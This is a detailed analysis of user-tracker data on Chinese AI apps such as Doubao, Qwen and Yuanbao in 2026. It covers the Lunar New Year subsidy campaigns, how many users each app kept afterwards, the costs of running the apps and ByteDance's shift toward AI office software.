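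A February column, Oman Observer's *China’s AI freebies are a show of fear and greed* (2026), argued that one-off subsidies are a poor way to build loyalty. Alibaba's numbers give some support to that view. More than 130 million people had made a first purchase through Qwen by 17 February, and the app had handled about 200 million orders by 23 February. The average buyer had therefore ordered about one and a half times, with a coupon available for much of the bill.

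## Why the trackers' figures for early 2026 differ

AICPB and QuestMobile both counted daily users over the holiday, and in two cases one tracker's figure is more than twice the other's. Pan and Goh reported AICPB's data on 25 February 2026. QuestMobile's peaks come from Morgan Stanley's review, which Wallstreetcn summarised. Tencent gave its own figure for Yuanbao on 18 February, according to iTiger's *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival*. Nikkei Asia gave MoonFox's ranking of the apps without daily figures. Except for the ranks, all numbers in the table are millions of daily users.

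| App | When | AICPB | QuestMobile | Company or insiders | MoonFox's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | December 2025 | – | – | over 100 (insiders) | – |
| Doubao | Early February | about 25 | 84 (10 February) | – | – |
| Doubao | 16 February | over 100 | 144.5 | – | 1 |
| Yuanbao | Early February | 20 | – | – | – |
| Yuanbao | Highest day | 50 (16 February) | 40.5 (16 February) | over 50 (Tencent) | 2 |
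| Qwen | Early February | under 10 | 7.07 (5 February) | – | – |
| Qwen | Highest day | 30 (16 February) | 73.5 (7 February) | – | 3 |

Some of these figures are compatible. "Over 100 million" and 144.5 million can both be true of Doubao on Gala night, and Diandian Data also reported that the app reached 100 million that day. The two estimates for Yuanbao differ by about 10 million, which is not surprising for two firms measuring a sudden rush. The trackers conflict more seriously over Doubao's level before the holiday, where QuestMobile's figure is more than three times AICPB's, and over the size and date of Qwen's peak.

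QuestMobile's figure is 3.4 times AICPB's for Doubao in early February, less than 1.5 times for Doubao on 16 February, 2.5 times for Qwen's peak and 0.8 times for Yuanbao's peak. AICPB therefore can't simply be counting a smaller part of the market, because that would lower its figures by about the same proportion for every app.

Some of AICPB's holiday figures may repeat what the companies had announced. Tencent had announced "over 50 million" for Yuanbao a week before AICPB gave its figure of 50 million, so AICPB's figure may not independently support Tencent's claim. AICPB's data also included nearly 200 million orders placed through Qwen, the same number Alibaba published that week, and an outside tracker would have trouble counting orders by itself.

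### Testing Doubao's daily figures

The average daily count can't be less than a seventh of the weekly count, because everyone in the weekly count opened the app on at least one of the seven days. Dividing the average daily count by the weekly count and multiplying by seven gives the average number of days a week on which a user opened the app. The table uses QuestMobile's mid-December figure of 155 million weekly users for this calculation.

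| Estimate of Doubao's ordinary daily use | Daily users (millions) | Share of weekly users | Days of use a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICPB, early February | about 25 | 16% | 1.1 |
| QuestMobile, January average | 74.5 | 48% | 3.4 |
| QuestMobile, 10 February | 84 | 54% | 3.8 |
| ByteDance insiders, December | over 100 | 65% | 4.5 |

If AICPB's figure is right, nearly all of Doubao's weekly users opened it on only one day of the week. That is hard to believe of an app that people use for homework and everyday questions.

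AICPB's daily figure looks worse against a more recent weekly count. Wallstreetcn's summary of QuestMobile's data gives Doubao an average of 179 million weekly users for "the year to date". It gives Qwen an average of 17 million for the same period, although Qwen had more than 120 million in each of three February weeks, so these averages must stop before the campaigns. A seventh of 179 million, the lowest possible daily average, is 25.6 million, slightly more than AICPB's estimate. If QuestMobile's weekly count is right, AICPB's daily figure is impossibly low, or barely possible after allowing for rounding.

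AICPB's monthly data also make the figure of 25 million daily users look odd. AICPB counted 167.91 million monthly users for Doubao in November 2025, according to Particle.news' *Alibaba's Qwen Tops Global AI App Growth in November*, and QuestMobile had counted 172 million in September. The two trackers' monthly figures are close, but their daily figures differ by a factor of three. The error is probably in AICPB's daily estimate or in the statement that Gala night was "about four times" the earlier level, which is the only basis for the 25 million.

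QuestMobile's figures imply use on three to four days a week, which is plausible, and they rise steadily. An AI-generated timeline in Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) puts Doubao at 78.7 million on 7 February, between the January average and the count for 10 February. The timeline names no tracker, but its figure for Qwen that day matches QuestMobile's 73.5 million, so both figures probably come from QuestMobile. If so, Doubao led Qwen by about 5 million even on Qwen's best day.

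The insiders' figure is also possible, but it would require people to use Doubao on more days, and it is at least 25 million above QuestMobile's January average. Web use could explain only about a seventh of that gap, even if every visit in a day came from a different person who didn't use the phone app. Doubao's website had 112.11 million visits in January, or 3.6 million a day, according to ToolsWithAI's *China AI Products Web Traffic TOP 20* (2026). The rest of the gap could come from Doubao's desktop program, from quoting the best day instead of an average, or from an undercount by QuestMobile. The better supported estimate for the phone app is 75 to 85 million users on an ordinary day in early 2026.

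### Qwen's peak and its starting point

QuestMobile puts Qwen's highest day on 7 February, nine days before AICPB's date of Lunar New Year's Eve. Other evidence fits QuestMobile's date much better. Alibaba's coupons began on 6 February and overloaded the app within hours. Qwen topped Apple's free chart from that day until 13 February, according to Diandian Data, and its orders averaged about 17 million a day in the first week and less than half that afterwards.

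The evidence on the size of the peak is weaker. Michigan Public, which used QuestMobile's figure, noted that Alibaba had not disclosed official numbers. AICPB's ceiling of 30 million daily users is possible even if QuestMobile's weekly figures are right. QuestMobile counted 165 million weekly Qwen users from 9 to 15 February, so under AICPB's ceiling they would have used the app on an average of at most 1.3 days each that week. That is low but conceivable for people who used it only to get one drink. Still, if AICPB has the date wrong, that is a reason to trust its peak figure less.

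The growth rate depends heavily on the starting figure. TechNode reported a 940% rise, from 7.07 million on 5 February, the day before the coupons, to a peak of 73.5 million on 7 February. The rise to the same peak is 332% from the 17 million that Wallstreetcn gives as the level before the holiday, and almost 1,200% from QuestMobile's January average of 5.7 million.

The 17 million is almost certainly Qwen's average number of weekly users, because a daily average that high would mean every weekly user opened the app every day. With 5.7 million users a day and 17 million a week, the average user opened it on 2.3 days a week, which is reasonable for a new assistant. The 332% rise therefore compares a weekly count with a daily one and should be ignored.

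### What Alibaba counted

Alibaba's totals for Qwen are monthly and cover more than the phone app. On 10 December 2025, the company said Qwen had passed 30 million monthly users, 23 days after its public test began. 陳韋廷 (2025) reported for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes that this total covered the app, the website and the desktop version. QuestMobile's 8.72 million was a weekly count of the phone app for 8 to 14 December.

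Differences in time period, platform and counting method can explain most of the gap. The tracker Xsignal counted 40 million monthly and 19 million weekly Qwen users in the app's first 30 days, a ratio of 2.1, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba's Qwen app hits 40 million users* (2025). Applying that ratio to QuestMobile's 8.72 million weekly users gives about 18 million monthly users, close to AICPB's November count of 18.34 million. The match is partly luck, since the periods differ, but it suggests that roughly 12 million of Alibaba's 30 million came from the website, computers or a more generous way of counting. Xsignal's weekly figure is still more than twice QuestMobile's, which the difference between weekly and monthly counts can't explain.

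The next milestone, 100 million monthly users, is less certain. Press reports gave this figure on 14 January 2026, and Alibaba had not officially responded when Deep News published *Alibaba's Qianwen Reportedly Surpasses 100 Million Monthly Active Users on C-Side*. Internet Info Agency (2026) said the total covered the "consumer (C-end) side" and mentioned the web and computer versions.

Outside estimates of Qwen's users in January are far below 100 million. AICPB's later monthly list implies about 31 million, and applying Xsignal's ratio of monthly to weekly users to QuestMobile's 17 million weekly users gives about 36 million. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) puts Xsignal's own monthly figure, which covers the web as well as the app, at 72 million. Qwen's website had 34.88 million visits in January, according to ToolsWithAI's list. Even if each visit came from a different person who didn't use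 the app, adding them would not bring AICPB's or QuestMobile's figure up to 100 million. The total may have included other Alibaba products. In December the company had put Qwen in the same consumer business group as its AI browser, Quark, and another browser, UC, but no published breakdown shows whether the 100 million included their users.

By February, company claims and tracker estimates were closer. In an account of its results published by Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba said that consumer-facing Qwen had passed 300 million monthly users "across all platforms". AICPB's list of 3 March put Qwen at 203 million, up 552% in a month (Yicai, 2026). Some English versions of the list give the figure as 2.03 billion because 亿, the Chinese unit for 100 million, is easy to mistranslate.

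Comparing a company's own user total with a tracker's figure for its rival can make the two look much closer than they were. In a newsletter on the red-envelope campaigns, the Asia Society compared Doubao's "about 163M" monthly users with Qwen's "above 100M" and concluded that Alibaba was "catching up fast". Those numbers give Doubao a lead of 1.6 to 1, but QuestMobile's weekly averages from before the campaigns, 179 million and 17 million, give it a lead of more than 10 to 1. Alibaba did catch up quickly a few days later, but only after it began paying for people's drinks.

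### Possible causes of the differences

The most important cause may also be the least documented: how each tracker chooses its panel and corrects for the panel's makeup. A panel is a sample of phones, and a tracker usually scales up the app use it measures there to estimate the total for the whole country. In an invented country with 100 phones, half belong to young people and half to older people. An app is on 30 of the young people's phones and 10 of the older people's, so the true total is 40. In a panel of eight young owners and two older ones, the app would be on about 5.2 phones on average, and a tracker that simply multiplies by ten would report 52. A tracker that corrects for age would report 40.

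An error like this can vary by app and by week. The Gala reached many older viewers, while Qwen's coupons appealed to people in their twenties, so a panel with too few older people would miss more of Doubao's surge than of Qwen's. But this remains a guess, because QuestMobile has not explained how it scales up its data, and AICPB published its holiday figures without describing its method. AICPB's founder, Li Bangzhu, has said that growth is hard to compare without standard measures across regions and platforms, according to Parameter.

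Android stores are a documented source of differences, though not for these two trackers. Diandian Data says that Doubao dominates both downloads and activity once Android is included, but it uses only Apple's App Store to track how each campaign affected the three apps. According to 云飞 (2026), *红果免费短剧用户量达4.3亿*, on the news site ifeng, Apple had only 20.92% of active devices in QuestMobile's data for September 2026.

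AICPB's figure for Gala night is too high to be a count of iPhones alone, although its low figure for early February might look like one. Apple accounts for about 268 million of the 1.28 billion users in QuestMobile's data, so an iPhone-only count would mean that more than a third of all iPhone owners opened Doubao that evening. QuestMobile's own count for the night was about one in nine users across all phones.

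Some of the figures cover more than apps. Alibaba and Xsignal include web use, and iResearch also includes personal connections to the models. Including web use can make a large difference to monthly totals, but its effect on daily totals seems too small to explain much of the gap. Yuanbao's website had 15.19 million visits in all of February, or about half a million a day, while Tencent's claimed daily total for Yuanbao was roughly 10 million above QuestMobile's count.

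iResearch also states that it counts devices, as in 李's figures for early 2025, which cover desktop computers as well as phones. Counting devices should give a higher number than counting people, because some people own several. Yet iResearch had 74.1 million devices for Doubao in March 2025, when QuestMobile had already counted more than 100 million users in February. Some other difference must have been large enough to outweigh this one. QuestMobile's total for all internet users is about 14% higher than CNNIC's count of people. If second phones caused all of that, they would still explain only a small part of a twofold or threefold gap between trackers.

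### What an AI-native ranking leaves out

QuestMobile's ranking of AI-native apps is a good measure of which standalone app people open, but most people who use AI on their phones also use it elsewhere. In May 2026 QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of AI-native apps (the category Doubao leads), 644 million of AI built into other apps, and 755 million of phone makers' assistants. These add up to 1.9 billion, far more than the number of people online in China, so many people must use more than one.

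QuestMobile says in a note to its ranking for the first half of 2026 that AI-native apps do not include the assistants that phone makers install, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026).

QuestMobile used to count phone-maker assistants as native mobile apps. *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告* (天天值得买, 2026) gives totals for March 2025 of 591 million monthly users for native mobile apps, 584 million for in-app AI and 209 million for websites on computers. Huawei's Xiaoyi and OPPO's Xiaobu ranked directly behind DeepSeek in the native category, ahead of Doubao. TechNode reported that the category's 499 million users in May 2026 were 85.4% more than a year earlier, which implies about 269 million in May 2025. The category is very unlikely to have lost more than half its users between March and May 2025. QuestMobile had moved the assistants out of it, so joining the two series would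 show a false drop.

The other categories matter less when measured by time. TechNode reported that users of AI-native apps spent an average of 183 minutes a month in them by May 2026. If the averages for the other two categories had stayed at their December levels of 34.7 and 5.7 minutes, AI-native apps would have had roughly three-quarters of the total time spent across the three categories. Leaving out phone-maker assistants therefore removes hundreds of millions of users from the count but very little of the time spent.

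Leaving out websites matters most for DeepSeek. Its site had 273.21 million visits in February, almost three times Doubao's 97.46 million, according to ToolsWithAI. Only 39% of DeepSeek's visits came from China, compared with 93% of Doubao's. DeepSeek still had more web visits within China, at about 107 million to Doubao's roughly 90 million, although it was far behind Doubao on phones.

### Where the trackers agree

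Every tracker with figures for the holiday ranked Doubao first, QuestMobile and AICPB by daily users and MoonFox in its ranking. AppInChina's *China LLM Index* (2026), which was updated in March and does not name its data source, gave Doubao 212.6 million monthly users, about twice as many as the next-largest app.

The trackers disagree on second place. QuestMobile's February averages put Qwen well ahead of Yuanbao, while MoonFox and AppInChina put Yuanbao second. AICPB ranked Yuanbao second by highest daily figure, at 50 million to Qwen's 30 million, but its monthly list put Qwen directly behind Doubao among Chinese apps. AppInChina put DeepSeek ahead of Qwen, at 93.2 million to 87.4 million, whereas MoonFox showed Qwen overtaking DeepSeek during the holiday.

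QuestMobile and AICPB also agree that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao rose steeply during the month's campaigns and then lost users, Yuanbao most of all.

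## March to December 2026: what became of the lead

The last holiday giveaways ended in mid-March. User counts from March on show how the apps did once the companies had largely stopped paying people to open them.

QuestMobile counted 345 million monthly users for Doubao in March, 166 million for Qwen and 127 million for DeepSeek, according to 每日新闻摘录's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026). Doubao had gained 101 million users in the first quarter, which implies that it grew 41% from about 244 million monthly users in December 2025. The much-quoted figure of 155 million for that month counts weekly users.

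### Monthly users from March to September

The table gives monthly users in millions. The last column divides Doubao's total by Qwen's, since Qwen was in second place.

| Month in 2026 | Tracker | What it covers | Doubao | Qwen | DeepSeek | Doubao's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | QuestMobile | Apps | 345 | 166 | 127 | 2.1 to 1 |
| June (May in TechNode) | QuestMobile | Apps | 382 | 167 | 130 | 2.3 to 1 |
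| June | Xsignal | Apps and websites | 528 | over 200 | 165 | at most 2.6 to 1 |
| July | Analysys | Apps | 338 | 145 | – | 2.3 to 1 |
| September | QuestMobile | Apps and mini-programs | 419 | – | – | – |

TechNode dated QuestMobile's half-year figures to May, but they are probably for June. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026), which reprints QuestMobile's own summary, gives the same total for all AI-native apps (499 million) and the same annual growth for June, and two consecutive months would hardly have identical totals. TechNode also reported that Doubao gained 13.78 million users between May and June. If Doubao had 382 million users in June, it had about 368 million in May and had been growing by 12 to 14 million a month since March without a big promotion.

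Doubao's lead over second place widened again after the holiday. Between March and June it gained 37 million users, while Qwen gained only about one million and DeepSeek three million.

The share of AI-native app users who used Doubao hardly changed. DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reported that QuestMobile counted 440 million users of these apps in March, which means 78% of them used Doubao that month. In June the share was 77%. The first-quarter figures suggest it was about 79% in December, if the 130 million users QuestMobile said the industry had gained all used AI-native apps. The Lunar New Year campaigns therefore seem to have brought many new people to AI apps without much changing Doubao's share.

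Analysys, another Chinese tracker, counted fewer Doubao users than QuestMobile but found the same lead over Qwen. Its total for all AI apps, 577 million in July, was larger than QuestMobile's, so it must define the category more broadly or count it differently. By its count, Doubao reached 59% of AI app users. The total fell by 0.4% in June, the first fall in 12 months, and then grew by 1.8% in July, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*. Growth was much slower than in February, when the market grew by 22.1%.

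Doubao ranked 16th among all apps in China in the first half of the year, according to QuestMobile figures reported in 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). WeChat came first, with 1.154 billion monthly users, and ByteDance's short-drama app Hongguo ranked 18th, with 368 million.

云飞 reported that Hongguo had passed Doubao by September, with 430 million users to Doubao's 419 million. Those totals include people who used an app only through a mini-program, a small version that runs inside another app such as WeChat. This wider definition may explain some of Doubao's apparent growth since June. The effect may be small, because Douyin had 1.029 billion users in both lists, but Doubao's total could depend more on its mini-program than Douyin's does.

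Alibaba's position was stronger than Qwen's rank suggests. Xsignal also put Alibaba's browser Quark at around 200 million monthly users, according to 杜 and 罗. Qwen and Quark together had more than 400 million, against 528 million for Doubao, though the combined figure double-counts anyone who used both.

### Daily users

QuestMobile reported that Doubao stayed at around 140 million daily users after the holiday peak. That was close to the 144.5 million QuestMobile had counted on the night of the Gala, and far above Doubao's February average of 95.8 million.

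Another QuestMobile statistic supports the figure of 140 million daily users in March. The firm put Doubao's average active rate for the first quarter at 33.5%, which probably means the share of monthly users who opened the app on a given day. That share was about 30% in January, so it must have been well above 33.5% in February, March or both. In March, 140 million daily users would have been 41% of the monthly total.

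By June Doubao had more than 200 million daily users, according to *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*, an investigation by 高 and 陈 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet LatePost. They did not name a source for the number. If it is right, daily users grew by more than 40% in about three months, while QuestMobile's count of monthly users grew by 11%.

Doubao probably grew less than that, because the two daily figures come from different kinds of sources. In December, insiders put Doubao at more than 100 million daily users, while QuestMobile's count was about a third lower. The gap between 200 million and 140 million is proportionally similar. If LatePost's figure also came from inside the company, the insiders' December figure is a better comparison, and it implies that daily use roughly doubled in six months.

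### Whose holiday users stayed

The March figures are a better test of retention than February's, because Alibaba was still paying for drinks in February. The table compares QuestMobile's daily users, in millions, before, during and after the campaigns. The last column shows how much of the rise from January to the peak remained.

| App | January average | Highest day in February | After the holiday | Share of the gain that remained |
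|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 74.5 | 144.5 | about 140 | 94% |
| Qwen | 5.7 | 73.5 | about 30 | 36% |
| Yuanbao | 7.0 | 40.5 | about 9 | 6% |

This reverses the February rankings, in which AICPB and Morgan Stanley both put Qwen first for retention. Morgan Stanley's analysts were right to doubt Qwen's figures while the coupons lasted. Qwen still kept about five times as many daily users as it had in January, a good result for an app that had been so small.

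The 94% overstates how well Doubao kept the people who came for the Gala. Its daily users fell after New Year's Eve and then rose again, so many of the 140 million may have arrived, or come back, in March. Schools reopened around then, which may have helped because students are the largest group of generative AI users. But Qwen and Yuanbao still ended up below their February averages.

The cost comparison also changes if it counts only the daily users each company still had above its January level. On Morgan Stanley's minimum spending estimates, ByteDance spent about 23 yuan per added user, Alibaba 206 yuan and Tencent 500 yuan. ByteDance's figure is again a minimum, and it includes growth that would partly have happened without the campaign. Even if the true cost were five times as high, ByteDance would have paid much less per user than Alibaba.

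Qwen looks stronger in Xsignal's monthly figures. It had 72 million users in January and 322 million in February, then between 170 and 190 million until it passed 200 million again in June. On this measure, Qwen kept 39% to 47% of its February gain in the spring and at least half of it by June. 杜 and 罗 concluded that some of the new users had stayed.

Both trackers can be right, because many people kept Qwen without using it often. In QuestMobile's March data, about 18% of Qwen's monthly users opened it on an average day, less than half the proportion for Doubao. One would expect this of an app that people open to order something.

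Yuanbao had 79 million monthly users in June, almost 40% below its February high, implying a peak of around 130 million. Its user count fell for two months in a row. 杜 and 罗 attributed the decline to Tencent's red-envelope campaign and cautioned against judging all of Tencent's AI work by it, since the company had shifted its focus to office software.

Doubao's user total in Xsignal's data rose by nearly 60% between January and June, from about 330 million to a record 528 million. It reached about 500 million in March and stayed near that level through June. Its lead over Qwen shrank from about 4.6 times Qwen's total in January to no more than 2.6 times in June. Doubao gained more users than Qwen, but Qwen grew faster in percentage terms because it started from a much smaller base.

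Doubao's media ranking also diverged from its user numbers. 杜 and 罗's newspaper, the *Beijing News*, publishes a monthly ranking with Xsignal of AI apps by media attention. Doubao led it from July 2025 to March 2026. Qwen ranked first from April through June, while Doubao fell to third. Doubao had a record number of users in the month it ranked third.

DeepSeek's experience in April suggests the same. The company released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April, and its app had its best month of the half-year. In May and June it was back to roughly 160 million users. By 2026, a new DeepSeek model had far less effect than R1 had.

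### How often people used Doubao

According to QuestMobile's autumn figures, the average Doubao user opened the app 72.0 times in September, the most of any app in the comparison, and spent 132.5 minutes in it. The average DeepSeek user opened that app 65.9 times but spent slightly longer in it, at 136.7 minutes.

The other assistants were far behind. Yuanbao's users opened it 38.7 times on average, Kimi's 26.2 times, and those of Qwen and Baidu's Wenxin fewer than 20 times, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). Yuanbao had lost many of its users since February, but those who remained opened it about twice as often as Qwen's users opened Qwen.

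Doubao's averages had fallen since June, and DeepSeek's had risen. The June figures below are worked back from the published percentage changes.

| Average per monthly user | June 2026 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, uses | 76.7 | 72.0 | −6.1% |
| Doubao, minutes | 143.7 | 132.5 | −7.8% |
| DeepSeek, uses | 62.3 | 65.9 | +5.8% |
| DeepSeek, minutes | 124.8 | 136.7 | +9.5% |

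As during the holiday, light users joining Doubao may have lowered its average without anyone using it less. QuestMobile counted 382 million Doubao users in June and 419 million in September, so one can calculate how little the newcomers would have had to use the app to cause the whole fall.

If the original 382 million users had not changed their habits, the extra 37 million would have needed to average about 23 uses and 17 minutes each in September. Twenty-three uses a month is plausible for a casual user, and more than Qwen's average. Seventeen minutes works out to about 45 seconds per use, which is short but possible for people who ask one quick question at a time.

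However, this requires nearly all of the 37 million to be new users of the app, and September's total also includes mini-programs. If the app's own audience had grown by only 5%, the newcomers could not explain the fall even if they had hardly used Doubao, so existing users must have cut back a little. Most likely, the newcomers and reduced use by existing users both contributed.

Doubao's users opened the app an average of 54.8 times a month in the first quarter and about 77 times in June, even though the app added tens of millions of users in between. The first-quarter average included many one-time visitors from the holiday, which may explain part of the rise.

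School holidays do not explain the later fall very well either, because September is a full month of term. DoNews reported that Doubao planned to switch off its answers to photographed questions during the national university entrance exam in June. If this had any effect, it would have reduced use in June.

DeepSeek's rising averages could mean that its users found more reasons to open the app, or that light users left, which raised the average. It is impossible to tell which without a count of its users in September.

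QuestMobile concluded from these figures that the "entrance war", the contest to be the app through which people reach AI, was nearly over and that companies now had to compete over frequent use, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). Doubao's large and fairly stable lead fits the first part of that conclusion. DeepSeek was much closer to Doubao in frequency of use than in total users.

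### What the users cost and earned

高 and 陈 estimated that by May, Doubao's app was using tens of millions of yuan worth of computing power a day. They started from the prices that ByteDance's cloud business charges developers, then adjusted for its profit margin and for how people use the app. They estimated that text chat cost only a few hundredths of a yuan per person per day. Reasoning, reading pictures, and voice and video calls, some of the functions that set Doubao apart from DeepSeek in 2025, cost several times or even dozens of times as much.

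The app earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on purchases. With 200 million daily users, that is less than 0.005 yuan per person. If computing cost around 33 million yuan a day, the cost per person was about 0.17 yuan, at least 33 times the revenue. This estimate excludes the cost of building data centres to train the models.

Some of 高 and 陈's assumptions may be too high. They assumed that people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day in Doubao, whereas QuestMobile's June figures imply about 9 minutes for each of 200 million daily users. Use on computers could account for part of the difference. But even if the true cost were only half their estimate, it would be many times what the app earned.

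Doubao had tried to earn money from shopping. By late May, people could buy restaurant deals, cinema tickets and guesthouse stays without leaving the app for Douyin, according to DoNews. Yet purchases through Doubao came to about 10 million yuan a day, or 0.05 yuan per daily user.

高 and 陈 argued that shopping through an assistant has limited appeal because many people enjoy browsing and do not want to save time on it. Qwen's 200 million orders in February are weak evidence against this, because Alibaba paid for much of each order and many were for drinks, which few people browse for at length.

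ByteDance also launched a paid version of Doubao on 24 June, after weeks of press reports about a "professional" edition. To cover computing costs of 1 billion yuan a month, it would need about 260 yuan a month from each subscriber if 1% of Doubao's 382 million monthly users paid, or about 52 yuan if 5% did. Subscribers would probably use the most expensive functions more than other users, which would raise the cost.

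Chinese consumers are not used to paying for such services. Chinese companies have long offered video meetings and office software free, and ByteDance itself drew users away from paid music and fiction apps by offering free ones. 高 and 陈 wrote that DeepSeek was also free and good enough for many tasks, so a paid assistant had to be clearly better.

The launch did not stop Doubao's audience from growing, since QuestMobile counted more users in September than in June. Average use fell over the same three months, but that could have had causes other than the launch, such as new users who opened the app less often or spent less time in it.

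ByteDance made much more money from its video model, Seedance. By June, Seedance had reached annual revenue of about $2 billion, nearly all from business customers, and brought in more than 1 billion yuan a month. 高 and 陈 wrote that this roughly offset the cost of Doubao's computing power, but that comparison leaves out Seedance's own costs. At a gross margin of 70%, about 700 million yuan a month would be left, enough to cover perhaps two-thirds of Doubao's computing costs.

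### Tokens grew faster than users

ByteDance's models were processing 120 trillion tokens a day by early April and 180 trillion by 23 June, according to *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026). The figure was just over 50 trillion in December 2025, so daily token use rose about 3.6-fold in six months, while Doubao's monthly users rose by 57%.

Chat in the Doubao app can explain only a small part of the 180 trillion tokens processed each day. Divided among 200 million daily users, that total comes to 900,000 tokens each, or 1,800 answers of 500 tokens. This is far more than ordinary chat would use, even counting the tokens needed to process each question and the earlier conversation.

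Outside companies that rent ByteDance's models may not account for most of the token use either. Businesses used 1,944 trillion tokens on China's public clouds in all of 2025, and ByteDance's cloud supplied 49.5% of them, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). ByteDance's share was about 2.6 trillion a day, less than a sixth of the 16.4 trillion that its models were processing in May 2025. Unless the cloud figure leaves out many customers, ByteDance's own products and internal work accounted for most of the tokens its models processed that year.

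Tan Dai, the head of the cloud business, attributed the growth to coding, AI agents and video generation. By June, more than 200 companies were each using over 1 trillion tokens a year, twice as many companies as at the end of 2025. Token volumes had therefore become an even poorer guide to the Doubao app's popularity.

ByteDance was also charging developers more for tokens. They paid 6 yuan for each million tokens they sent to Doubao 2.1 Pro, released on 23 June, and 30 yuan for each million it produced. Both prices were 88% higher than those of the Pro model ByteDance had launched in February. The increase suggests that ByteDance did not expect to earn its money mainly from consumers.

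### ByteDance turns to office software

高 and 陈 traced the change in ByteDance's priorities to the spring, when senior staff visited Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had far fewer users than OpenAI but earned large sums from businesses, especially through its coding tool, Claude Code. Soon after the visit, ByteDance began moving AI resources from consumer products such as Doubao to products for companies.

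In July, ByteDance reorganised Doubao, its cloud business and its workplace app Feishu (known abroad as Lark) around a common strategy for business customers. Its revenue from AI models had reached an annual rate of $4 billion, according to *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026). *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was the most any Chinese company had disclosed. Doubao's app earned less than 1 million yuan a day, so it would have contributed little more than 1% of the $4 billion if ByteDance included it.

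The amount was small by American standards. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) reported estimated revenue of $11 billion a year for six Chinese companies combined, including $4 billion for ByteDance, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 25 August ByteDance launched Doubao Work, a separate product that breaks an office task into steps, carries them out, and works closely with Lark. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* described the launch as part of a general move by Chinese internet companies into workplace AI after they spent billions of yuan on consumers.

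A month later, ByteDance was cutting around half of the team of about 50 people responsible for the strategy and evaluation of Doubao's chat product, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026), which cited LatePost. Some were to move to Feishu or to work on making money from Doubao, and others faced redundancy. ByteDance was still improving the chat experience, but it apparently thought that Doubao could keep its lead with fewer people working on it.

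Despite Doubao's brand, ByteDance trailed Alibaba and Tencent in the new market for AI office products. QuestMobile counted 193 million monthly users of these products in October, 84.4% more than in July. 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen Office had 46.7 million, Tencent's WorkBuddy 36.7 million and Doubao Work 19.3 million. Doubao Work had launched only two months earlier, but its total was less than 5% of the Doubao app's September total.

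The companies' own figures also put ByteDance behind Tencent. On 18 November, ByteDance announced that Doubao Work had passed 8 million daily users and 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from business customers (李, 2026, *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*). Tencent announced the same day that WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and annualized revenue of over $500 million.

Caixin's Chinese site concluded that Tencent led in users and ByteDance in making money (财新网's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026)). The totals don't clearly support the claim about money, because Tencent's $500 million is about 3.4 billion yuan, well above ByteDance's 2 billion.

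The two sums measure different things, though. Tencent annualized one week's revenue, and 吕 (2026), in *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据，AI办公进入实战期*, noted that a month is normally the shortest reasonable period for this. ByteDance counted recurring payments from companies, which are usually steadier, but it had help from Feishu's existing customers, who might have paid ByteDance some of the 2 billion yuan anyway.

Even so, Doubao Work's annual recurring revenue was at least five times the Doubao app's annualized June revenue, with about one twenty-fifth as many daily users. The office products also used far more computing power per person than the consumer app. WorkBuddy's users went through more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million each. That total was more than half of what all of ByteDance's models had processed in June.

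ByteDance was more willing to offer competitors' models in its office product than it had been in Doubao. On 12 November it added models from Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek to Doubao Work. Companies that pay for software may care more about being able to choose a model than users of a free assistant do.

### Doubao's position in early December

At the start of December 2026, Doubao was China's most used AI app by a wide margin. QuestMobile counted 419 million monthly users for Doubao in September, more than twice Qwen's June total of 167 million. To match Doubao by September, Qwen would have had to gain about 250 million users in three months, as many as Xsignal recorded for it during the February giveaway.

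The figure of more than 200 million daily users comes from press reports. If it is right, Doubao had about twice as many daily users as a year earlier.

On 24 November, ByteDance's Doubao team opened an invitation-only trial of Xiaodou, a personal AI assistant separate from the Doubao app, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026). If ByteDance releases Xiaodou widely, trackers may count it as another AI-native app. Doubao's own total could then stop growing or fall while ByteDance's AI audience kept growing.
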